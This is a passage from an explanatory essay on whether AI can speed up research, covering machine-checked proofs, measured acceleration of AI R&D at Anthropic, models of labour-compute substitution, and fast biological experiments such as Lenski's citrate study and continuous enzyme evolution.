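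The 3SUM result illustrates the difference. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Halving the number of steps would require a list of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The method is useless for saving time, but it matters because it shows that a barrier many researchers had relied on doesn't exist. They now have to work out why, and which of their other results still hold.

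If the goal is human understanding, reading time limits progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about papers, though AI could shorten that time with better explanations. But an engineer who needs a theorem to guarantee that a program is safe can use it without understanding the proof, and AI mathematicians could build on theorems that no person has read. The production of usable theorems could therefore accelerate for years while human understanding advances at about its old speed.

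### Proofs about software

Formal verification proves that a program behaves correctly on every input the proof covers, whereas software developers usually test only a limited number of inputs. Verification has been rare because it takes so much expert labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

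Claude's work on the 123 libraries was very different from the seL4 team's, so it shouldn't be counted as 2,460 person-years (123 libraries times 20 years). The seL4 team proved that the code of a whole operating-system core does what a detailed specification requires. A typical result in the new project shows only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library gives the right answers, or that a larger input is safe.

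The narrower task is also much easier to run in parallel. A memory error means much the same thing in every library, so nobody has to define correct behaviour anew each time, and proofs about different libraries rarely depend on each other. The project is strong evidence that AI has made a scarce kind of labour abundant. Measuring the speed-up fairly would require Claude to repeat the seL4 proof, or human experts to verify some of the 123 libraries.

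As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that requirement. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a proof checker cannot detect that this requirement is missing.

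### One round of AI research

AI research is also done on computers, but its experiments are less like checking a proof. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, divides the work into two kinds. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, collect data and keep experiments running. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence of steps and notes that existing benchmarks mostly test the engineering.

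A round that ends in a new model goes roughly as follows.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Reading earlier work, proposing and ranking ideas | Very little |
| Code | Writing and debugging | Running the tests |
| Small experiment | Setting it up, spotting errors, stopping it early | The run itself, and the wait for free chips |
| Large training run | Watching for failures | Many weeks on a large share of the company's chips |
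| Evaluation | Writing tests and analysing results | Letting the model finish long tasks |

More chips shorten the wait for small experiments, because many can run at once. They help less with a large training run, because much of its computation is sequential. Some evaluation is sequential too, since a test of whether a model can do a week-long task can't end until the model finishes the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

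Suppose a round of research takes 120 days: four for the idea, eight for the code, eight for the small experiments, 90 for the large run and ten for the evaluation. If AI produced the idea and the code instantly, the round would still take 108 days, making it only 11 per cent faster.

Most ideas, however, never get their own large run. Researchers test them in small experiments and combine the successful ones in the next large run. Each round of small experiments would take eight days instead of 20, so 11 consecutive rounds, rather than four, would fit into the 90 days of a large run. New models would arrive hardly any sooner, but each could contain more than twice as many improvements. Growth could then still be super-exponential but, by Ord's theorem, not singular.

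### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. It estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

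The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. These models may misjudge the work of their own family, and averaging thousands of ratings would not remove this error. The share of projects Claude leads could also rise without people's work getting any faster. If researchers led 100 projects and Claude added 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude would lead 26 per cent of the total. Ratings that accounted for each project's importance would reduce this problem.

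Even an accurate share does not measure how much faster the work gets done. By Amdahl's law, making 26 per cent of the work instantaneous would speed up the whole by a factor of 1.35. The true effect could be smaller if the work Claude leads still has to wait for experiments, or larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

Other measures give very different results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company judged in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

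These figures can all be roughly right. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, and engineering is only part of research, so the gain shrinks at each stage. The fourfold figure is also self-reported and probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

Some evidence suggests that AI is also improving at the scientist's part of the work. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing one good next step is easier than planning a year of research, but day-to-day research involves many such choices.

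### Has AI progress accelerated?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside test. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including staff numbers and training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

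The main measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

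METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. According to Globaia, an organization that summarized the assessment, the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from faster growth in training compute. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

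Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

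Doubling the pace does not necessarily make growth super-exponential. Equal yearly gains on the capabilities index correspond roughly to exponential growth in the computing power and algorithmic efficiency behind a model, so a faster yearly gain means a higher percentage growth rate. But comparing two periods can't show whether that rate is still rising or rose only once.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Combined with METR's estimates of 1.4 to 1.9 for the later acceleration, this would put the current pace at roughly 2.7 to 3.6 times that of 2022 and 2023. The earlier acceleration makes a continuing rise look more plausible, but the three rates shouldn't be treated as points on a single self-improvement curve. The 2024 acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering,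 and with more training by trial and error. AI was doing very little AI research at the time, so a feedback loop can't explain that acceleration, though it may explain much of the later one.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Tadepalli's model, like the growth equation for AI research, leaves out the compute that experiments need. The main objection to a software-only explosion, one without additional chips, is that this compute could run short.

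Suppose AI supplies 100 times as much research labour while the chips available for experiments stay the same. More labour could lead to better-chosen experiments, fewer mistakes and more learned from each result. The question is how far this can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is what θ measures. Economists usually state it as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where

θ = 1 − 1/σ

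If σ is above 1, more labour can always make up for missing experiments. If σ is below 1, the number of experiments sets a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per employee. In their basic model, σ is 2.58, so companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee for each 1 per cent fall in its relative price. Companies evidently found it easy to substitute between compute and researchers.

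In their alternative model, the research input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than raw computing power. If a company's main model becomes ten times as large, the same research budget pays for a tenth as many full-size experiments. The largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each full-size experiment became more expensive relative to hiring a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without these experiments. The estimate for σ in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

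If labour and experiments start out equally important, 100 times as much labour raises research effort about 35-fold in the basic model but not at all in the alternative one.

The data are too weak to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A different constant ratio would not change the result, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make both estimates wrong.

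### Between the two estimates

If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show, a software-only explosion needs a β below zero, meaning that progress gets easier as the field advances. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition applies, and λ/β must be greater than 1. At exactly 1, the condition becomes

labour's share of research × λ/β > 1

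If λ/β is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, labour would need a share of at least 53 per cent. Its actual share may be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing major AI models. At that share, λ/β would have to exceed 3, and only the upper ends of the widest published ranges are that high. This middle case is therefore less favourable to an explosion than it looks, although spending on past models may be a poor guide to what labour could contribute if it were nearly free.

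Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by asking how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. Their condition for an acceleration that sustains itself has three parts:

return on research effort × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the return on research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. By their estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or the next doubling will take longer, which gives the threshold of about 15 per cent per point.

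The estimate that AI has so far raised productivity by only 9 per cent per point comes from Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, staff would have become about nine times as productive.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. But research effort depends only partly on people's productivity. If labour had a one-third share, a fourfold productivity gain would raise research effort by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per point. The calculation can't show whether the threshold is close with present data.

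Compute can also become a limit because some algorithms, like the transformer, bring much larger gains in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = training compute × (algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is lower)

If training compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further, from 100 to 1,000, adds nothing until the company has more compute. But researchers may have found algorithms that need more compute because companies kept building larger models, and they might find different ones if compute stopped growing.

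### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Researchers' expectations fall between these extremes. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills and 30 times the speed, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The interviewees estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit.

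One researcher said that experiments were already queuing for computing power, so abundant labour would not speed up research enormously. Others expected substantial gains from catching subtle mistakes before a run began, stopping unpromising runs early and making every experiment as informative as today's best ones. Small experiments would benefit most, because writing the code is much of the work they require. Their value depends on whether the results carry over to larger models, and sometimes they don't. For example, training a model on human feedback works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2.

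The sample was tiny, the interviews took place in March 2024, and the interviewers knew the participants through their professional networks. The scenario also assumed that the supply of computing power would keep growing at its recent rate, so the answers are not estimates for a software-only explosion. They would presumably have been lower if computing power had been held fixed.

Estimates also differ for smaller speed-ups. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. It estimates that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies a figure of about eight times. The table shows what each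 estimate implies if every doubling of labour brings the same percentage gain.

| Estimate | Increase in research labour | Increase in pace | Gain from each doubling of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, lowest answer | 900 times | 2 times | 7% |
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 2 times | 14% |
| AI Futures Project | about 8 times | 2 times | 26% |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 2 times | 35% |
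| Forethought, highest answer | 900 times | 20 times | 36% |

METR's later finding fits the lower requirements better. If progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October, mostly because of AI, the 40-fold requirement would mean that its staff's productivity had risen about another tenfold since April. It seems more likely that the requirement was too high, although AI may also contribute in ways that a measure of staff productivity misses.

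Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as finding neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns so far. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the compute objection, in which extra thinking achieves almost nothing. But Anthropic's compute supply was growing during the period METR studied, so the assessment does not test what would happen if that growth stopped. According to The Decoder, compute remains the one limit on the pace of progress even in Anthropic's scenario of fully self-improving AI.

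An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Tasks without a cheap check

METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear test of success. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities these tasks require from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. AI could keep getting better at improving its own algorithms, because each change can be scored, while improving much more slowly at vaguer work. They think an acceleration limited to software, games, mathematics and similar fields is more likely in the near term than a general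 one.

The same divide exists within AI research. Researchers can measure in minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but may not know whether a new architecture is better until they have trained a large model with it. Improvements that are quick to test also tend to offer limited gains. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts that are easy to check, then progress slows until it can improve the others.

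Test results from 2026 are consistent with this. AI models generally did better on optimization problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but the models' success rates on complex debugging problems were still low.

When AI makes many attempts and few are good, a quick but slightly unreliable check can pass mostly bad answers. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is good, and a test passes every good answer but also one bad answer in 1,000. Out of a million attempts, ten good answers and about 1,000 bad ones pass. About 99 per cent of the answers that pass are therefore bad, and running more copies of the AI doesn't improve the ratio. Researchers then need a second, more careful test, and its speed and cost limit how many attempts are useful. A proof checker avoids this problem because it almost never accepts a false proof.

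The only way to test the hardest judgements may be to wait. A researcher who chooses a new direction for a field may not learn for years whether it was a good choice. People develop "research taste" from a few such outcomes and from the experience of others. An AI can read about the same outcomes and practise on thousands of small decisions with results within hours, but it is uncertain whether skill at small decisions carries over to large ones. Participants in a workshop described by Toner and colleagues disagreed about whether AI research would accelerate or level off. They also had different assumptions about how the research works, so new data might not settle the disagreement.

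A field with a clear test can still progress slowly if the test is physical. One researcher Forethought interviewed pointed out that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors all need data from the real world, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the amount of thinking available. The researcher suggested using the abundant thinking to design laboratories that give faster feedback, and thought they might look quite unlike laboratories built for human staff.

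## Fast-replicating organisms and parallel biological trials

Experiments on microbes come closer to the speed and scale of software tests than most physical experiments do. Some bacteria divide in under half an hour, and a small flask can hold billions of them, each a separate trial of its mutations. Experiments on flies, mice and people involve far fewer trials and take much longer.

### Generation times

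Generation time is the average time from one generation of an organism to the next. For a bacterium, that is the time one cell takes to divide into two. The table gives typical values in good conditions.

| Organism | Generation time | Time for 1,000 generations | Research it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | 9.4 minutes | 6.5 days | Copying DNA, making proteins |
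| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes | 2 weeks | Evolution, enzymes, most genetic engineering |
| Baker's yeast | about 90 minutes | 2 months | Cell division, genes that yeast shares with animals |
| HeLa, a line of human cancer cells | 17 hours | 2 years | Human cell biology |
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | about 3.5 days | 10 years | Development, nerves, ageing |
| Fruit fly | about 10 days | 27 years | Heredity, behaviour |
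| Mouse | about 11 weeks | 210 years | Diseases of mammals, immunity |
| Human | about 27 years | 27,000 years | Human disease itself |

An experiment that needs 1,000 successive generations is routine in bacteria and impossible in mice. Most experiments need far fewer generations, but animal experiments are still slow. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, Malina considers it nearly impossible to complete a full experimental cycle with mice in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000. How far results from fast-replicating organisms apply to slower ones is a separate problem.

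Bacteria probably can't be made to divide much faster. Every cell needs ribosomes, the structures that make its proteins. According to Nahas, in *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, an *E. coli* ribosome adds about 15 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) per second. A ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,500 amino acids, so one ribosome takes around eight minutes to make the proteins for another, which is not far below the generation time of *V. natriegens*. Attempts to speed up bacteria have gained little so far. Korean researchers gave a slow strain of *E. coli* two extra places to start copying its DNA, which cut its doubling time from 60 minutes to 56. Other researchers removed every gene they could from a different bacterium, and it grew more slowly.

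A fast-growing organism is also of little use without tools for working with it. *V. natriegens* is the fastest-growing harmless bacterium reported so far, according to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*. Biologists isolated it in 1958, but for decades they used it mainly for teaching. *Is faster always better?* reports that interest grew only after 2016, when researchers developed ways to engineer its genes.

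### How many mutations one flask can try

Cells occasionally make mistakes when they copy their DNA. For a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the database BioNumbers lists 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per letter of DNA per generation, or about one new mutation for every 1,000 new cells. The genome has about 4.6 million letters, and each can change into any of three others, so there are 13.8 million possible single-letter changes.

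Ten billion new cells, which fit in a few millilitres of dense culture, therefore contain about ten million new mutations. An average letter changes 2.2 times, and about 89 per cent of all letters change at least once. Covering every specific change takes more cells, because some changes occur several times while others don't occur at all. If all changes are equally likely,

share of changes tried = 1 − e^(−N × μ/3)

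where N is the number of new cells and μ (mu) is the mutation rate per letter.

The rate is uncertain. Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, sequenced 19 genomes of bacteria that had evolved for up to 40,000 generations. They counted only mutations that leave the cell's proteins unchanged, because natural selection has little effect on these. They estimated a rate of 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per letter, less than half the other figure.

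| New cells | Changes tried, higher rate | Changes tried, lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7% | 3% |
| 10 billion | 52% | 26% |
| 100 billion | 99.9% | 95% |

One generation of ten billion cells thus produces a large share of all possible single-letter changes, and 100 billion cells produce nearly all of them. Some kinds would still be missing, because mutations aren't equally likely. Wielgoss and colleagues found that one kind of letter swap was 14.5 times as common as its reverse.

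Pairs of changes are much harder to find. At the higher rate, a new cell has about a 1 in 14 billion chance of carrying a given change. The chance that it acquires two given changes at once is 1 in 190 billion billion, so finding such a cell in one generation would take about 19 billion flasks of ten billion cells each.

Two successive changes need only one flask if the first helps the cell grow. Among 14 billion new cells, about one has the first change. After 34 doublings, which take 11 hours at 20 minutes each, that cell has about 17 billion descendants, and about one of them also has the second change. This is an extreme case of the trade between depth and width in the earlier search problems.

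The shortcut fails if the first change has no benefit by itself, because selection then doesn't make its carriers more common. If each change has a chance u of occurring per generation, then after t generations a share of about u × t of the cells carry each change, and about (u × t)² carry both. In a steady population of ten billion, the expected number of cells with both reaches one after about 140,000 generations, or five years of dividing every 20 minutes. Halving that wait would take four times as many flasks, and the wait is longer if the first change is harmful. Some results in biology therefore take many generations even in the fastest-replicating organisms.

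### Lenski's twelve flasks

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began the longest-running experiment on how bacteria evolve over many generations. He filled 12 flasks with genetically almost identical *E. coli*, a little sugar and some salts. Every day since then, apart from some interruptions, someone has moved 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask. The experiment had reached 82,000 generations by the time it returned to Michigan State University after three years in Texas (Mauger, 2025, *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*).

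At one generation every 20 minutes, 82,000 generations would take just over three years, but this experiment took 37. The bacteria multiply 100-fold each day, which is only 6.6 doublings, then run out of sugar and stop growing until the next transfer. Because the daily transfers limit the number of generations, a faster-dividing strain would run out of sugar sooner but complete no more generations per day.

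The routine also takes a lot of work. In *Return of the coli* (2025) and earlier posts on the project's site, Barrick reports more than 12,000 daily transfers, 4,349 of them by one laboratory manager, Neerja Hajela. The team freezes samples every 500 generations so it can restart a line after an accident. In August 2024, one of the 12 lines was 2,500 generations, or more than a year of transfers, behind the others because of past contamination.

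The frozen samples also let researchers compare bacteria with their own ancestors. The lines were still improving after more than 60,000 generations, though a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected them to reach their best possible growth within a few thousand, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. But mutations with large benefits became steadily rarer, as *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* notes. In the growth equation, β was above zero, and although short generations made progress fast, they didn't make it accelerate.

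### Citrate in 15 years or nine weeks

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present because the gene for the protein that brings citrate into the cell is switched off. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to use citrate. A copying error had duplicated the gene and put one copy next to a switch that stays on in oxygen. Further mutations made the new ability efficient, and the flask became cloudier as the population grew.

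None of the other 11 lines has done the same. To find out why, Zachary Blount, then Lenski's doctoral student, restarted the line from frozen samples taken at 12 different times. If a single rare mutation were enough, citrate users should have appeared about equally often from every starting point, but if earlier mutations were needed first, citrate users should have appeared mainly from later samples.

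Blount tested 40 trillion cells, according to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, and found only a handful that could use citrate. Most came from samples taken after 27,000 generations, and none came from the original ancestor or its early descendants. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) presents this as evidence for historical contingency, the idea that what a population can evolve depends on its past.

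At the mutation rates above, if one-twelfth of the cells came from the ancestor, each possible single-letter change would have occurred about 100 to 240 times among them. It is therefore very unlikely that a single such change could have made the ancestor grow on citrate. The test is less conclusive for rearrangements like the one that occurred, because their rates are different and less predictable.

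Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, challenged the idea that the bacteria needed a long history to evolve citrate use. In Lenski's flasks, cells could live on sugar whether or not they used citrate. Van Hofwegen's team gave their bacteria either citrate alone or citrate with a little other food that soon ran out, and left them for a week or more. Once any other food was gone, only cells that used citrate could keep growing.

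| | Lenski's experiment | Direct selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time between transfers | 1 day | 1 week or longer |
| Citrate users | 1 line out of 12 | 46 independent mutants |
| Time to appear | about 15 years | usually 3 to 11 weeks |
| Generations | about 31,000 | as few as 12 to 100 |

The comparison included Lenski's own strain, which took nine weeks to gain the ability to use citrate, even with the same low amounts of sugar and citrate as in Lenski's flasks. At about six generations a week, that is roughly 54 generations. The mutations were of the same class as in Lenski's line, and a strain without the citrate gene never gained the ability. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long wait in Lenski's experiment was an artefact of its conditions.

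Blount and Lenski disputed this criticism. The disagreement was partly about definitions, such as whether the change counted as a new species or as new genetic information. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor considered it more a matter of semantics than science. Minnich and Hovde still defend their side in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025).

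Both sets of results can be right. Blount's replays kept conditions similar to Lenski's while the bacteria evolved, and under those conditions history mattered. Later work, summarized in the paper on cross-feeding, suggests why. Bacteria in the line had earlier adapted to living partly on acetate, a waste product of other cells. That seems to have changed their metabolism so that taking in a little citrate helped them slightly instead of harming them. When citrate is almost the only food for days, even an inefficient ability to use it helps, and the bacteria need much less prior adaptation. Still, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, considered it unclear why the change had taken so long and had happened in only one line.

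The second experiment cut the research time from 15 years to nine weeks. Its organism was no faster, but it used a better way of selecting for the result. An AI that was good at designing experiments might find many such shortcuts. But Van Hofwegen and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Lenski's line had already evolved the ability to grow on citrate, and in a 1982 experiment by the biologist Barry Hall, bacteria had begun doing so by accident within two weeks. In an open-ended experiment, researchers can't select for a result they don't yet know to look for.

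### Continuous evolution of enzymes

When researchers know what they want, they can select for it through directed evolution. They produce many variants of a gene, measure how well each one works, keep the best and repeat. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using this method to improve enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions.

An ordinary round of directed evolution takes about a week, according to Harvard Magazine, so 1,000 rounds would take about two decades. In 2011, Kevin Esvelt and others in David Liu's laboratory at Harvard developed PACE (phage-assisted continuous evolution), which does 1,000 rounds in six weeks. Researchers put the gene they want to improve into a virus that infects only bacteria. The virus can reproduce only if the gene does its job, and the better the gene works, the more offspring the virus has. The best versions of the gene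 therefore become more common without anyone measuring and picking them.

Newer methods remove other delays. PRANCE, which Malina describes, uses robots to evolve proteins without constant human attention. T7-ORACLE, which Scripps Research in California announced in 2025, adds a second DNA-copying system to *E. coli*. This second system copies only the chosen gene and makes mistakes about 100,000 times as often as the cell's normal system. The gene therefore changes quickly while the rest of the genome stays stable, and each cell division can serve as a round of evolution.

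| Method | Rounds per week | Time for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary directed evolution | 1 | 19 years |
| PACE | about 170 | 6 weeks |
| T7-ORACLE | up to about 500 | 2 weeks |

A higher mutation rate also makes pairs of changes much easier to find. When the chosen gene mutates 100,000 times as often, a given pair of changes within it appears about once in 19 billion new cells, instead of once in 190 billion billion. The whole genome could not mutate this fast, because nearly every new cell would carry about 100 mutations, many of them harmful.

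Continuous evolution methods have sped up evolution enormously, but the T7-ORACLE system already completes one round per cell division, and cells can't divide much faster. By Ord's theorem, that limit rules out singular growth. Continuous evolution fits the pattern of a large jump in speed followed by a new, steady pace.

Running more populations helps in a different way, by letting a laboratory keep the best of several evolutionary routes. A single population, even if run for longer, may get stuck on a mediocre route. In 2013, Liu's team evolved four initially identical virus populations toward the same goal. All four reached it, but by different routes and with varying success. Small, seemingly random early changes ruled out other solutions later because some mutations work badly together. AIRA2's teams of AI agents had a similar advantage over a single agent.

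Malina points out that directed evolution needs a measurable goal and a limited set of possibilities to search. Researchers can select for a faster enzyme but not for an explanation of why a cell ages. PACE also worked only in *E. coli* when Harvard Magazine described it, though other laboratories were trying to adapt it to mammalian cells.

### Testing every gene in one flask

Human cells divide too slowly for experiments that span thousands of generations, but researchers can test many of them at once. In a pooled screen, they switch off a different gene in each cell and grow all the cells together. A short DNA tag in each cell identifies the gene that is off. After the cells grow for a while, perhaps with a drug, researchers use a sequencing machine to count the tags. If a gene's tag has become rare, the cells with that gene switched off grew poorly.

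Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Researchers who test four ways to switch off each gene, with 500 cells for each way, need 40 million cells, which is practical. They can test all the genes in one round, a serial depth of 1, whereas a laboratory testing ten genes a week would take almost 40 years.

A screen still takes time because small differences in growth only show up after many divisions. Suppose losing a gene makes cells divide 10 per cent less often. These cells double 18 times while normal cells double 20 times, so their share falls to about a quarter of what it was. HeLa cells take two weeks to double 20 times. Using more cells would make the count more accurate, but it wouldn't make them divide faster.

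Testing every pair of genes would also take too many cells. There are 200 million possible pairs among 20,000 genes, so even with only one way to switch off each pair, 500 cells per pair would mean 100 billion cells. Researchers therefore choose a small share of the pairs to test, and better AI could make a large difference by predicting which pairs matter.

Pooling works only if a simple count can reveal the result. Researchers who want to see how each treatment changes the appearance of cells usually keep the samples apart. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that robots at the drug company Recursion in Salt Lake City can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week this way, on plates with 1,536 small wells each. That is about one plate every seven minutes, day and night. An AI system then analyses the images of the cells.

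### Laboratories run by AI

At Recursion, AI mostly interprets results, but in other laboratories it also chooses the next experiment. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robotic laboratories, connected the AI model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston. The task was to produce a protein more cheaply by using cells' protein-making machinery outside living cells. In two months, the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures and reduced the cost by about 40 per cent compared with a published benchmark.

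The task suited automation unusually well. The protein glows green, so instruments can measure it quickly and clearly. The reactions used no living cells, so nobody had to insert DNA into bacteria and wait for them to grow. The robots could also test many mixtures at once.

GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the results and propose new experiments. If there were ten rounds in the two months, each lasted about six days, so the AI's hour was less than 1 per cent of the time. A model that thought ten times as fast would have shortened the work very little, although one that chose better mixtures might have needed fewer rounds. Working out how much of the saving came from the model and how much from the robots would require a comparison in which people, or a simple search program, planned the same number of tests.

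The model made at least one mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. When the team offered it new ingredients, it included so many that the amount of water came out negative. The technicians ran the experiments anyway, in a slightly larger volume.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes new materials. Robots mix and bake powders and measure the products, and an AI system interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments. The lab now runs these rounds roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the lab, believes the speed also changes how people think, because they lose interest in a question if they have to wait three months for the answer.

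The A-Lab is also the best-known example of the risks of such speed. In 2023, a paper in *Nature* reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the measurements supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction. This is the problem of unreliable checks from the last section. Identifying a powder from its X-ray pattern is harder than seeing whether a sample glows green.

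It is unclear how much faster research becomes overall. Michael Witherell, who directs the national laboratory that helps operate the A-Lab, wants to show that AI can double the pace of science, a modest goal compared with a laboratory that works 100 times as fast as a person. Roche says AI helped it develop one cancer drug candidate 25 per cent faster.

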